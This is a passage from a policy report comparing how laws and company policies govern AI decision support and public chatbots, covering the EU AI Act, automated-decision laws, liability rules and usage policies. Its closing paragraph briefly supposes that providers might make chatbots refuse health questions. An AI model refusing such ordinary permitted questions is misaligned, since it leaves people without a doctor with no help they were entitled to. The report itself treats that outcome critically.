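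That second reason holds only if someone has the time and a motive to check. A party's lawyer may have both, but a dispatcher has neither during a call. It might be better to draw the line according to whether the decision-maker will normally see the original material. A judge who heard the witness needs less protection from a faulty transcript than one who relies on an AI summary of a file that nobody else has read. The Commission partly recognises this when it says that software summarising the key arguments in a transcript may be high-risk.

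### Too wide or too narrow?

In September 2023, while the Act was being negotiated, more than 100 civil society organisations, including European Digital Rights, asked legislators to remove the exception. They considered it a loophole because it would let developers decide whether their own systems were high-risk.

That objection still applies to the final law, because the provider assesses its own system and no authority has to agree before the system goes on sale. The Commission points to safeguards. Providers must write down which condition they rely on and why their system does not profile anyone, and must register the system in an EU database. Authorities can ask for the assessment, order corrections and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. These checks may discourage obvious abuse, but an authority that intervenes after a system is in use can't undo the decisions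 the system has already influenced.

Businesses may instead complain that the filter exempts too few systems from high-risk classification. The law firm Osborne Clarke, in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), warns that the filter could be narrower than many providers expect. Under the draft, a provider whose software evaluates individual cases can't avoid this classification by showing that its errors are rare or that users often ignore its output. A small company with a cautious, well-tested tool could face the same duties as a company with a poor one.

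The draft's narrow reading addresses much of the civil society criticism, at least for tools that score people or recommend decisions. The larger gap is now at the first step, which is whether a tool is on the list at all. The provider of an exempt casualty map has to document and register it. The provider of a call transcription tool does not, because the tool is not on the list, and tightening the filter would not change that. The Commission can amend both the list and the filter's conditions without new legislation, within limits set by the Act.

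### What providers and users must do

Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, use suitable data, keep technical documentation and test accuracy, among other duties. Article 14, on human oversight, also requires them to design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, reject or reverse that output, and stop the system. These people must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, particularly when the system provides information or recommendations for human decisions.

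Article 14 is a rare case of a law explicitly mentioning over-reliance on AI output, but awareness is a weak remedy, since flawed advice misled even the trained physicians in the first Pakistani trial. The article does not set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A provider might try to satisfy it with a warning, a training manual and a button for rejecting the output, none of which shows that anyone will reject the right outputs. Green's proposal is more demanding because it would require an agency to have evidence that its planned oversight works.

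Under the Act, organisations that use high-risk systems ("deployers") must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Some deployers, including public bodies, must also assess a system's likely effects on fundamental rights before they use it. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission is seeking comments on a template for these assessments until January 15, 2027. The template could improve oversight more than Article 14's general wording does if it required deployers to say how they will detect when staff accept wrong outputs.

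A 2026 amendment weakened the Act's separate duty on training. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They now have to take measures to support that knowledge but need not guarantee any particular level, according to the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The amendment also changed parts of Article 6 on product safety, but not the four filter conditions.

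### New dates

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. It took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the duties for listed uses were due to apply. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* sets out the new timetable.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
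|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as court drafting tools and emergency call software | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

Legislators gave two main reasons for the delay: technical standards were late, and national authorities had not finished setting up the bodies that will supervise and assess these systems. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the law. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first of these standards, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. Providers therefore have no finished standard for meeting Article 14.

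Some existing systems will have even longer to comply. The Commission explains that the high-risk rules generally apply to systems on the market before a cut-off date only if their design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems that public authorities use must comply by August 2, 2030, even without such a change. A court that bought a drafting tool before the cut-off could therefore keep using an unchanged version without Article 14's safeguards until that date.

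## What changes legally when a person signs the decision?

The EU AI Act keeps a listed system in the high-risk category even if a person makes the final decision. Several other laws on automated decisions impose duties only when human involvement is missing or too slight to count, so a signature can free an organisation from having to explain a decision or offer an appeal. The signature can also affect who pays if the decision causes harm.

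### One officer under six sets of rules

Suppose a loan officer is allowed to open each applicant's file and reject any of a system's recommendations, but approves 98 out of 100 and spends less than a minute on each. If five of the 100 recommendations are wrong, the officer has caught at most two of the errors. If only one is wrong, the officer may have caught it. The time spent is stronger evidence of inadequate review than the approval rate is, because nobody can read a long credit file in under a minute.

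The officer in the table works for a bank in the first four rows and for a government loan programme in the last two.

| Rule | Operative words | Does it cover the officer's decisions? |
|---|---|---|
| EU, GDPR Article 22 | "solely" | Probably, if the approval is a formality |
| UK, Article 22A | "no meaningful human involvement" | Probably, for the same reason |
| California | "without human involvement" | Yes, if the officer looks only at the output |
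| Colorado | "non-de minimis factor" | Almost certainly |
| US federal agencies | "a principal basis" | Yes, unless the officer reviews the file independently |
| Canadian federal agencies | "assists or replaces" | Yes, even if the officer reads every file |

### Europe's "solely" and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make them only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. European data protection authorities said in 2018 guidance that a signature alone does not take a decision outside the article, although a literal reading of "solely" would allow it. Under the guidance, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result. The European Commission proposed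 in November 2025 to make solely automated decisions easier to justify, but kept the word "solely".

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) went further in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about a refused loan. The case is usually called SCHUFA, after the German credit agency that had scored the applicant. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it (ruling quoted by the law firm Michalsons). The CJEU then sent the case back to a court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption applied.

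The court gave two main reasons (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The first was the German court's finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The second was that applicants would lose their right to learn the logic behind the decision if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, since the bank did not know how SCHUFA calculated its scores. The second reason is stronger, because the first only shows how often refusals followed low scores.

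After the SCHUFA ruling, a company that sells scores can't assume that its customer's signature makes the customer the only decision-maker. The loan officer's 98% approval rate would be good evidence that the bank draws strongly on the system. The ruling has less direct effect on criminal justice, because a separate EU directive covers the use of personal data by police and criminal courts.

Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with looser rules, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* explains that the rules, which took effect on February 5, 2026, allow such decisions subject to safeguards instead of generally banning them. People can challenge a significant automated decision and ask for a person to intervene. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026),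 a report for London councils, advises that human review must be "more than a token gesture".

According to the government's summary, *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 data protection and privacy changes*, British police can skip the safeguards for reasons such as to avoid obstructing an inquiry, but must then reconsider the decision with meaningful human involvement as soon as reasonably practicable. That review may come too late to prevent harm to someone already under arrest.

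### California asks what the reviewer did

California's rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, and the duties they impose begin on January 1, 2027. Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology* quotes the three requirements for human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

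The loan officer meets the third requirement and perhaps the first, but can hardly meet the second in under a minute unless the file is very short. If the bank gave the officer ten minutes and the officer used them, the decisions would fall outside the rules, even if the approval rate stayed at 98%. Applicants would then lose the right to opt out of the automated process or appeal to a person. Spending more time on the file therefore helps satisfy California's test, but the test does not cover whether the output had already shaped how the officer read the file.

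### Colorado presumes influence from agreement

Colorado repealed its 2024 AI law before it took effect. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, also applies from January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned in May that a legal challenge by xAI could delay it, but Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave the January date on November 20.

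The law covers an output that "materially influences" an important decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. People who receive an unfavourable decision must be given an explanation within 30 days. They can also ask for a review by someone who considers the primary evidence and "does not default to the system output", to the extent commercially reasonable.

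It is usually impossible to tell what the decision-maker would have decided without the output. Under the October 6, 2026 version of the state attorney general's draft rules, an output is therefore presumed to have influenced the decision if it concerned the applicant, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the decision was consistent with it. The organisation can rebut this presumption, for example by showing that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information.

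In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects to the presumption on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, arguing that the test confuses correlation with causation and "penalizes accuracy", since reviewers of a good tool will usually agree with it. The objection is fair, but the presumption only decides who has to produce evidence. The bank can record how its officers work, while a rejected applicant has no way to find out.

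The attorney general has already shifted in favour of businesses on a related point. Byte Back (2026), a law firm's blog, describes two tests in the August draft. The first was whether the decision-maker had seen the primary evidence or only the output before deciding. The October draft adopts the second, which gives weight to whether the output played a significantly smaller role than other information. Byte Back expected the second test to be easier for companies to satisfy. That test also relies on people knowing what influenced them.

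### "Principal basis" and Canada's wider rule

The White House budget office (OMB) requires US federal agencies to carry out testing, impact assessments and monitoring when an AI output is "a principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. Its 2025 memorandum calls these uses high-impact, and a use can qualify with or without human oversight. OMB presumes that many uses are high-impact, including those in bail, diagnosis, emergency services and federal loans, but an agency can document why a particular use is not.

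The most direct answer to the example is in the federal personnel office's guidance, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026), which covers only hiring and does not bind OMB. It treats the question as "functional, not formal". If officials in practice "ratify AI outputs without independent review", the output is a principal basis for the decision, regardless of the written procedure. Written reasons that merely restate the AI's do not change this.

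The same guidance lets an agency avoid the high-impact category if the official's own review supplies the justification. Like the *Loomis* rule on sentencing, this test does not account for the AI output's influence on that review. An officer who has read "reject" may sincerely cite a late payment that would not have mattered had the screen shown "approve".

Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making, revised in 2025, covers any technology that "assists or replaces" the judgement of a human decision-maker. It requires federal departments to assess a system's likely impact and adds duties as the impact rises. At the highest impact levels, a person must make the final decision, so human involvement is one of the duties and doesn't exempt a department from the others. This approach creates more work, because even a department with excellent reviewers has to do the assessment. But nobody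 has to determine how an officer reached a decision to know whether the rules apply.

Few of these rules cover the professionals who use the tools described earlier. Colorado's law does not list courts or policing, and it exempts most medical providers and FDA-regulated devices from its main duties. California's rules apply to businesses, and OMB's memorandum applies only to federal agencies. None of the three covers a county judge in Wisconsin who reads a risk score.

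### The moral crumple zone

Even where no such law applies, a person who signs a bad decision may take the blame for it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a complex system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame even if they had little control over it. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, except that the operator protects the system and its makers.

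One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots made serious errors in flying the plane. Because of automation, they had little practice at flying by hand at that altitude, and they had to take over without reliable speed readings. Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes.

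The loan officer could be in the same position. If the bank expects 60 approvals an hour and later dismisses the officer for missing an error, it has punished the officer for a pace the bank set. But the label does not fit every case. The Detroit investigators who relied on face recognition had time to check an alibi, so it was fair to blame them as well as the software. A useful test is whether the person had the time, information and authority to catch the error.

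Colorado's law addresses part of this problem by dividing liability in discrimination suits between the developer and the organisation using the tool, according to each one's share of the fault. Contracts cannot shift that liability from one to the other. This stops the developer from passing all the risk to the organisation, but it does not stop the organisation from blaming an employee.

### How mock jurors judge doctors

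A doctor usually commits malpractice by falling below the standard of care that a reasonable doctor would provide. In 2019, the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen argued that this rule encourages doctors to use AI only to confirm standard treatment, since they could be sued for departing from it on an AI's advice.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer tested how ordinary people judge doctors who receive advice from an AI. They gave 2,000 US adults a story in which an AI recommended either standard or unusual treatment, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm. Participants judged doctors more favourably for accepting advice to provide standard care than for rejecting it. When the AI recommended unusual care, doctors who rejected the advice gained no comparable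 benefit. Jurors may therefore be more tolerant of doctors who follow an AI than the legal analysis implied.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 US adults about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The table shows the share who would hold the radiologist liable.

| Missed condition | No AI used | AI missed it too | AI found it |
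|---|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 56.3% | 50.0% | 72.9% |
| Lung cancer | 65.2% | 63.5% | 78.7% |

Rejecting a correct AI finding raised the share by 16.6 percentage points for the brain bleed and 13.5 for the cancer. When the AI also missed the condition, the share was slightly lower than with no AI, but the differences could be due to chance. Telling participants how often the AI raised false alarms made them much more forgiving in the brain bleed case.

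Participants responded individually to short written stories, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together. Most malpractice claims also never reach a jury. The direction of the effect is still plausible, because a patient's lawyer can make the simple argument that the doctor ignored a tumour the AI had flagged.

### What immunity leaves uncovered

American judges cannot be sued for damages over their judicial acts, even when they make grave errors. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), the Supreme Court protected a judge who had approved the sterilisation of a 15-year-old girl without a hearing. A judge who signs a ruling containing AI fabrications may face an appeal or a misconduct complaint, but would not have to compensate the losing side.

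Police officers have a weaker protection, qualified immunity, which blocks damages unless they violated a "clearly established" right. Few courts have ruled on arrests that began with an AI output, so an officer can often argue that no earlier case had clearly established the right. Cities cannot claim this immunity, but a claimant must show that the city's own policy or custom caused the violation. Robert Williams's settlement with Detroit included $300,000, which shows that a claim against a city can succeed when there is strong evidence of poor procedure.

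Suing the developer may not provide a remedy either. June Rodgers sued the foundation behind the Public Safety Assessment after a man released under New Jersey's bail system allegedly killed her son. A federal appeals court ruled in 2020 that the assessment was not a "product" under the state's product liability law. That decision set no binding precedent, and other states define products differently. But if the judge is immune and the score does not legally count as a product, someone jailed because of a faulty score might only be able to ask for another bail hearing.

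### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will treat software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, and earlier products stay under the previous rules. An injured person has to prove a defect, harm and a causal link, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or causal link when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the injured person shows that it is likely.

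The most important rule for decision support may be that a manufacturer's liability to the victim stays the same even if someone else's mistake contributed to the harm. If defective software misses a bleed and a radiologist signs the report, the patient can claim the full loss from the manufacturer. The radiologist's own liability still depends on national law. This works against the moral crumple zone, because the radiologist's signature no longer protects the manufacturer.

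A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. A wrong output does not prove a defect, because even a good diagnostic tool will sometimes be wrong. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, so a patient could argue that the manufacturer should have anticipated automation bias, but no court has settled the point.

The directive also covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological damage, and certain losses of property and data. A defendant wrongly jailed because of a score could not claim under it for the loss of liberty itself, and a rejected borrower could not claim for the lost loan.

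### Which way the incentives push

Doctors have a legal reason to act on an AI's alarm, since the juror results suggest that ignoring a correct one increases their risk of being found liable. Following a false alarm usually means an extra scan, which seldom leads to a lawsuit even if it doesn't help the patient. Doctors therefore have a legal incentive to order more tests, and it is strongest where jurors never learn the tool's false alarm rate. When the AI finds nothing, the results give doctors little legal reason to change how carefully they look.

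Judges face no such financial risk, so publicity and elections matter more to them than liability. Under the automated-decision laws, banks and other organisations benefit from showing evidence of human review. They might respond by having officers spend more time on each file, or by adding a box for officers to tick to say they have read it. Colorado's presumption would have more effect if the attorney general accepted only records that are hard to fake, such as which documents the officer opened and a provisional decision entered before the AI output appeared.

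Liability may discourage hospitals from logging doctors' decisions before and after they see the AI's output, because a patient's lawyer could use the log to show exactly when a doctor overruled a correct alert. Many US states already keep some hospital quality reviews out of malpractice trials. Extending that protection to analyses of these logs, but not to each patient's own record, would let hospitals study their errors without hiding the facts of a case from the person harmed.

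## How do frameworks for general-purpose models compare with rules for decision support?

Regulators and companies approach the models behind public chatbots differently from decision support because a general-purpose model has no single task whose error rate a regulator could check. According to European Parliament Research, the EU AI Act regulates AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. Regulation by risk suits the problem of wrong advice much better, but public chatbots mostly come under regulation by capability.

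### A stated use or a measured capability

Rules for decision support begin with the software's intended purpose. Once a manufacturer states that its software detects heart attacks, a regulator can ask how many it misses, judge how bad a miss would be and set the manufacturer's duties accordingly. The manufacturer would have almost none of those duties for an appointment scheduler.

Frameworks for general-purpose models start with what a model could do, whoever uses it. The AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must then assess systemic risks, which are dangers that arise from those capabilities and could spread widely. This approach makes sense for dangers such as pathogen development, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen is dangerous whatever its developer intended.

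Capability tests are poorly suited to detecting wrong advice, because they mostly measure whether a model can do dangerous things well, and a wrong diagnosis is a failure. A more capable model may give fewer wrong answers but still mislead the people who trust it most.

### Wrong advice in the general-purpose frameworks

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary guide to the AI Act's duties for these models, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Its safety chapter requires developers of the most capable models to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Manipulation is the closest of these to decision support, since it includes influence on "high-stakes decision-makers", which could mean judges. But the definition concerns the strategic distortion of beliefs,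 so it does not cover ordinary errors, such as a chatbot mistaking a heart attack for a strained muscle.

Developers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights. The Code lists a tendency to "hallucinate" as one possible source of such risks. A developer could therefore conclude that bad medical advice to millions of people is a systemic risk, but the Code does not require that conclusion.

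The Code's reporting rules do apply to individual cases. A developer that learns that its model was involved in a death has ten days to send the EU's AI Office a first report. But the developer may never find out, because the family of someone who died after staying at home with chest pain may not know that a chatbot had reassured the patient.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the Code also requires developers to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The people who hold them need enough staff, money, information and computing power. These responsibilities are all held within the developer's company, while the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems also require a trained person at the hospital or court to oversee the output in use.

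The companies' own safety frameworks are narrower. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also concentrate on catastrophic dangers.

OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. Medical advice could conceivably cause that much harm. In the earlier illustration, wrong answers led 4,000 ChatGPT users a day to put off urgent care. If one in 100 of them died or suffered grave injury, the total would be 40 a day, or about 14,600 a year. These rates are invented, and the chatbot may also send many people to hospital in time. But OpenAI's criteria also require the harm to be immediate or impossible to remedy,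 which poorly describes harm that builds up one patient at a time and that an update could stop.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addresses wrong advice much more directly. Its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) lists 12 risks, including confabulation, in which a model confidently states something false. NIST's example is a false summary of a patient's records that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. Another risk, "human-AI configuration", covers automation bias, over-reliance and algorithm aversion. NIST suggests actions for each risk, but they are voluntary and include no maximum error rate.

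AILuminate (2024), a chatbot safety test from the AI benchmarking consortium MLCommons, includes "specialized advice" among its 12 hazards. The category covers health, legal, financial and election advice. The test sends a chatbot thousands of separate prompts, and other AI models grade the replies. Since nobody acts on the replies or asks follow-up questions, the grades don't measure whether people make better decisions with the chatbot.

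The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats misleading advice as a reliability problem and automation bias as a risk to human autonomy. The report and NIST's profile describe the problem better than the documents with more legal force do, but neither imposes any duties.

### Who must review medical and legal advice

The companies' contracts with their users contain more specific rules. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on November 20, 2026, and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) dates from December 2024. The table compares both policies with Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, the most detailed of the three.

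| Situation | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer's product gives people medical or legal advice | "Appropriate involvement" of a licensed professional, if the advice is tailored and requires a licence | A qualified person must review each recommendation before the individual receives it | No qualified reviewer required |
| AI output leads to a high-stakes decision | Human review of automated actions | Review by a qualified person who can change the output | Human supervision of automated decisions that seriously harm someone's rights |
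| Honesty about AI | No claim that the AI holds professional credentials | The person must be told that AI was used | No deceptive claims of expertise |
| Policing and criminal justice | Law enforcement uses need OpenAI's approval | No making or suggesting decisions | No separate rule |

Anthropic's medical category includes interpreting someone's symptoms to decide how urgently they need care. Someone with training or experience in the field, and a licence where the law requires one, must review these outputs. General information, internal drafts and explanations of a diagnosis a qualified person has already given need no review. According to Anthropic's *Usage policy update*, the requirements in August 2025 applied only to outputs that reached consumers. They now depend on whether the output gives advice to an individual or makes a decision about them.

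In criminal cases, Anthropic is stricter than the EU. The AI Act classes software that drafts a criminal sentence as high-risk but allows it, while Anthropic bans any use of its models to suggest a sentence, an arrest or a release. Anthropic does allow courts to use its models for legal research, and to have a model recommend the outcome of a civil case if a qualified person reviews the recommendation.

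OpenAI's rule on tailored medical advice has become looser. *API usage policy*, a developer's post on OpenAI's forum, quotes an older version that required "review by a qualified professional" for such advice. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* quotes a later version that barred users from providing it without a professional's "appropriate involvement". Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice* reports that many users took the later version to mean that ChatGPT would stop answering medical and legal questions.

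The November version applies to people "building or offering" tools that advise others, so someone who asks about their own chest pain doesn't violate it. It also doesn't specify what the professional has to do, so a clinic could argue that a doctor who helped design its chatbot was appropriately involved, even if no doctor saw any of its answers.

Google's policy covers automated decisions but not advice. Its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) were stricter, barring developers from using Google's models in clinical practice or to provide medical advice.

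These policies are contracts between a company and its users, so a patient harmed by a breach may have no way to enforce them. Bloomberg Government describes the disclaimers about legal advice as a way for AI companies to shift liability to users.

### The health products those companies promote

OpenAI's *Responsible and safe use* advises people to check important health and legal matters with a qualified expert before acting. Yet when OpenAI released GPT-5, it presented ChatGPT as a place to get help with health questions, according to Tom's Guide. OpenAI described ChatGPT Health as a support for medical care, not a tool for diagnosis or treatment. A patient who asks what is causing a pain and receives a likely answer may not notice the difference between support and diagnosis.

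Anthropic announced in January 2026 that Claude could connect to people's health records and explain test results in plain language. Its usage policy would require a qualified reviewer if a business used Claude to diagnose customers from their test results, but not if the business used it to explain a doctor's diagnosis. A conversation can easily move from explanation to diagnosis, for example when a patient who has understood a result asks whether a new symptom is related to it.

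Google offers health models that other companies can build into their products. Its *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* bars those companies from using the models to make automated decisions in healthcare.

The usage policies bind customers, not the companies that write them. A start-up that offered the public a diagnostic chatbot based on OpenAI's model might need to involve a licensed professional, but OpenAI can offer ChatGPT Health without breaking its own policy. This difference can be reasonably defended, since OpenAI can test and monitor its own product but cannot see everything a start-up has changed. OpenAI does test health answers with its HealthBench benchmark (2025), which grades replies to 5,000 realistic conversations against criteria that 262 physicians wrote. But OpenAI decides what to test and what score is good enough.

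### Paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft

In the EU, that kind of promotion could have legal consequences under one paragraph of the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI. The AI Act defines a system's intended purpose by its provider's instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. The concept comes from product safety law, and LexisNexis observes that it fits poorly with products like ChatGPT, which have no single aim. A provider could call its chatbot a general assistant and argue that it is not intended for any of the Act's high-risk uses.

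In paragraph 12, the European Commission rejects that argument. If a provider's materials present a system as broadly applicable and do not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission treats those uses as part of the system's purpose, particularly when they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service does not help if the provider's examples or marketing promote it. Any limits must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the materials.

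Suppose a company advertises a chatbot for any task at work, shows a court clerk using it to draft a ruling, and excludes judicial use only in its terms of service. The Commission would treat the chatbot as high-risk. If the company removed the court example and stated the exclusion wherever it described the product, the chatbot would probably avoid that classification, even though it could still draft a ruling. A judge who used it that way would be misusing it. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026), foreseeable misuse is not by itself part of the intended purpose.

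DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) interprets the paragraph as presuming that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes. Many providers advertise uses in recruitment, legal research and public administration, so the law firm expects that excluding high-risk uses in their terms may not be enough.

The effect on medical advice is less certain. The Act's list includes triage of emergency patients, which might cover a chatbot that advises people whether chest pain needs an ambulance, or only tools for hospitals and emergency services. Other medical software becomes high-risk through medical device law, which has its own test of intended purpose, so paragraph 12 cannot make a chatbot a medical device.

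### Industry's objections

The consultation on the draft guidelines closed on July 23, 2026. In *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns*, Borak (2026) reports that business groups fear the guidelines will put general-purpose AI in the high-risk category. BSA, a software industry association, argues in *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act’s Risk-Based Approach* (2026) that paragraph 12 replaces the Act's test of purpose with a "capability test". BSA reasons that the distinction between general-purpose and high-risk systems would then disappear, because no provider can technically block every foreseeable high-risk use.

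This overstates the requirement. The Commission asks for a consistent description of the product's limits, not a technical barrier to every use. But when a product's main appeal is that it can do almost anything, its provider needs to know what counts as an adequate description. BSA's *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026) asks for examples of contract terms and documentation that would suffice. The Commission could add these without weakening the rule.

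The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry objected in July 2026 that the paragraph blurs the line between intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. The objection is weak when a provider advertises the system for the use in question, but stronger when its marketing doesn't mention that use, because the main evidence of the provider's purpose is then that people could foreseeably use the system that way.

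BSA would make the downstream user responsible instead. Under Article 25 of the Act, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the provider's duties. This is sensible for a company that turns a general-purpose model into a triage product, but much less so for a hospital whose doctor types symptoms into a public chatbot, because the hospital would have to test and document a system whose design and training data it cannot see. The original provider must normally share information with the new one, but the Act lifts that duty if the original provider clearly ruled out high-risk uses. BSA's solution also leaves nobody responsible when a patient uses a chatbot privately, because the patient has no duties under the Act. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

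BSA has a better argument about components. Under the draft, a tool that would be exempt on its own can lose its exemption when another company builds it into a high-risk system. The first developer may not know about or control the second company's product, so the duties should fall mainly on the company that combined the parts.

The German chamber also wants the Commission to exempt most decision support that stays under meaningful human oversight. By contrast, the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, criticised examples in the draft guidance that seem to let human oversight remove a system from the high-risk category, and asked for more emphasis on automation bias, according to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance*. The experiments with planted errors support this concern, since professionals accepted many wrong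 outputs that they were free to reject.

### The same wrong reassurance by three routes

Suppose a man is having a heart attack, and an AI describes his chest pain as probably muscular and not urgent. The table compares this error in a hospital tool built for emergency doctors and in a public chatbot whose provider states no medical purpose. The entries for the chatbot are inferences from general rules.

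| Question | Hospital tool, used by a doctor | Public chatbot, used by a doctor | Public chatbot, used by the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do US device rules apply? | Yes, because the advice is urgent | Probably not | Probably not, unless the provider promotes it for such advice |
| Do EU device rules apply? | Yes, probably in Class III | Probably not | Probably not |
| Do the AI Act's high-risk duties apply? | Yes, from August 2028, or from December 2027 for emergency triage | Possibly, under paragraph 12 or Article 25 | Possibly, under paragraph 12 |
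| Do usage policies require a qualified reviewer? | Anthropic's does if the tool uses its model | The doctor can be the reviewer under Anthropic's policy | Not clearly, since the rules are aimed at people who advise others |
| Who must test it on chest pain? | The manufacturer, with an outside assessor in the EU | Nobody, unless the chatbot counts as high-risk | Nobody, unless the chatbot counts as high-risk |
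| Who must check the answer? | The doctor, with trained oversight under the AI Act once its duties apply | The doctor, as a professional duty | Nobody, though OpenAI advises users to consult an expert |

If the hospital tool runs on a general-purpose model, the Code of Practice can apply to the model in all three cases. But this error does not fall under any of the four risks that developers must always assess.

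A doctor using a general-purpose chatbot faces the same patient and time pressure as one using the hospital's tool, but nobody had to measure how often the chatbot misses a heart attack. The hospital may not even know that the doctor used it. Covington notes that FDA's January guidance does not address medical chatbots for clinicians or the generative AI behind them. A hospital can reduce the problem by providing a tested tool and banning others, but staff may ignore the ban, as Judge Neals's intern did by using ChatGPT.

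Patients have the least protection. A patient using a chatbot at home has less training than a doctor and no test results, yet may be the only person who checks its answer.

The rules also favor companies that keep a product's purpose vague. A company that builds an app for chest pain and states that purpose must meet the device rules, while a company whose chatbot answers the same question among thousands of others may avoid them. Paragraph 12 would reduce that advantage in the EU for uses on the Act's list. In the United States, FDA can consider a company's advertising as well as its label, but it is debatable whether a chatbot promoted in general terms for health questions is a device.

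### By use, by user or by model

Regulating by use lets authorities demand an error rate for the task that matters and leave harmless tasks alone. This works well for the hospital tool but badly for products that people use in ways their makers never specify. It also gives those makers a reason to specify as few uses as possible.

The case for regulating by user is that laypeople are less equipped to catch an error and often have nobody else to check the answer. But a public chatbot usually can't verify who is typing, so a provider would have to treat everyone as a layperson or trust what users claim about themselves. Treating everyone as a layperson would make answers safer for patients but could make them less useful to doctors. Professional status also doesn't reliably predict who will catch an error, as the trained physicians in Pakistan showed.

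The main argument for regulating by model is that only the developer can retrain a model, and one improvement can reach every hospital tool and chatbot built on it. The AI Act already requires developers to tell companies that build on their models about the models' capabilities and limits. But testing the model alone misses much of the problem. In the Oxford experiment, the models did better on their own than people did when using them.

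For public chatbots, a rule could instead be based on observed use. A company that reports that millions of people ask its chatbot about health every day cannot plausibly call health advice an unforeseen use. Regulators could require the company to test the chatbot with real users on a short list of dangerous situations, such as chest pain and sudden severe headache, and to publish the results. Providers might respond by refusing health questions, which would hurt people who have no doctor to ask. They would have less reason to refuse under a duty to test and publish than under full device regulation.
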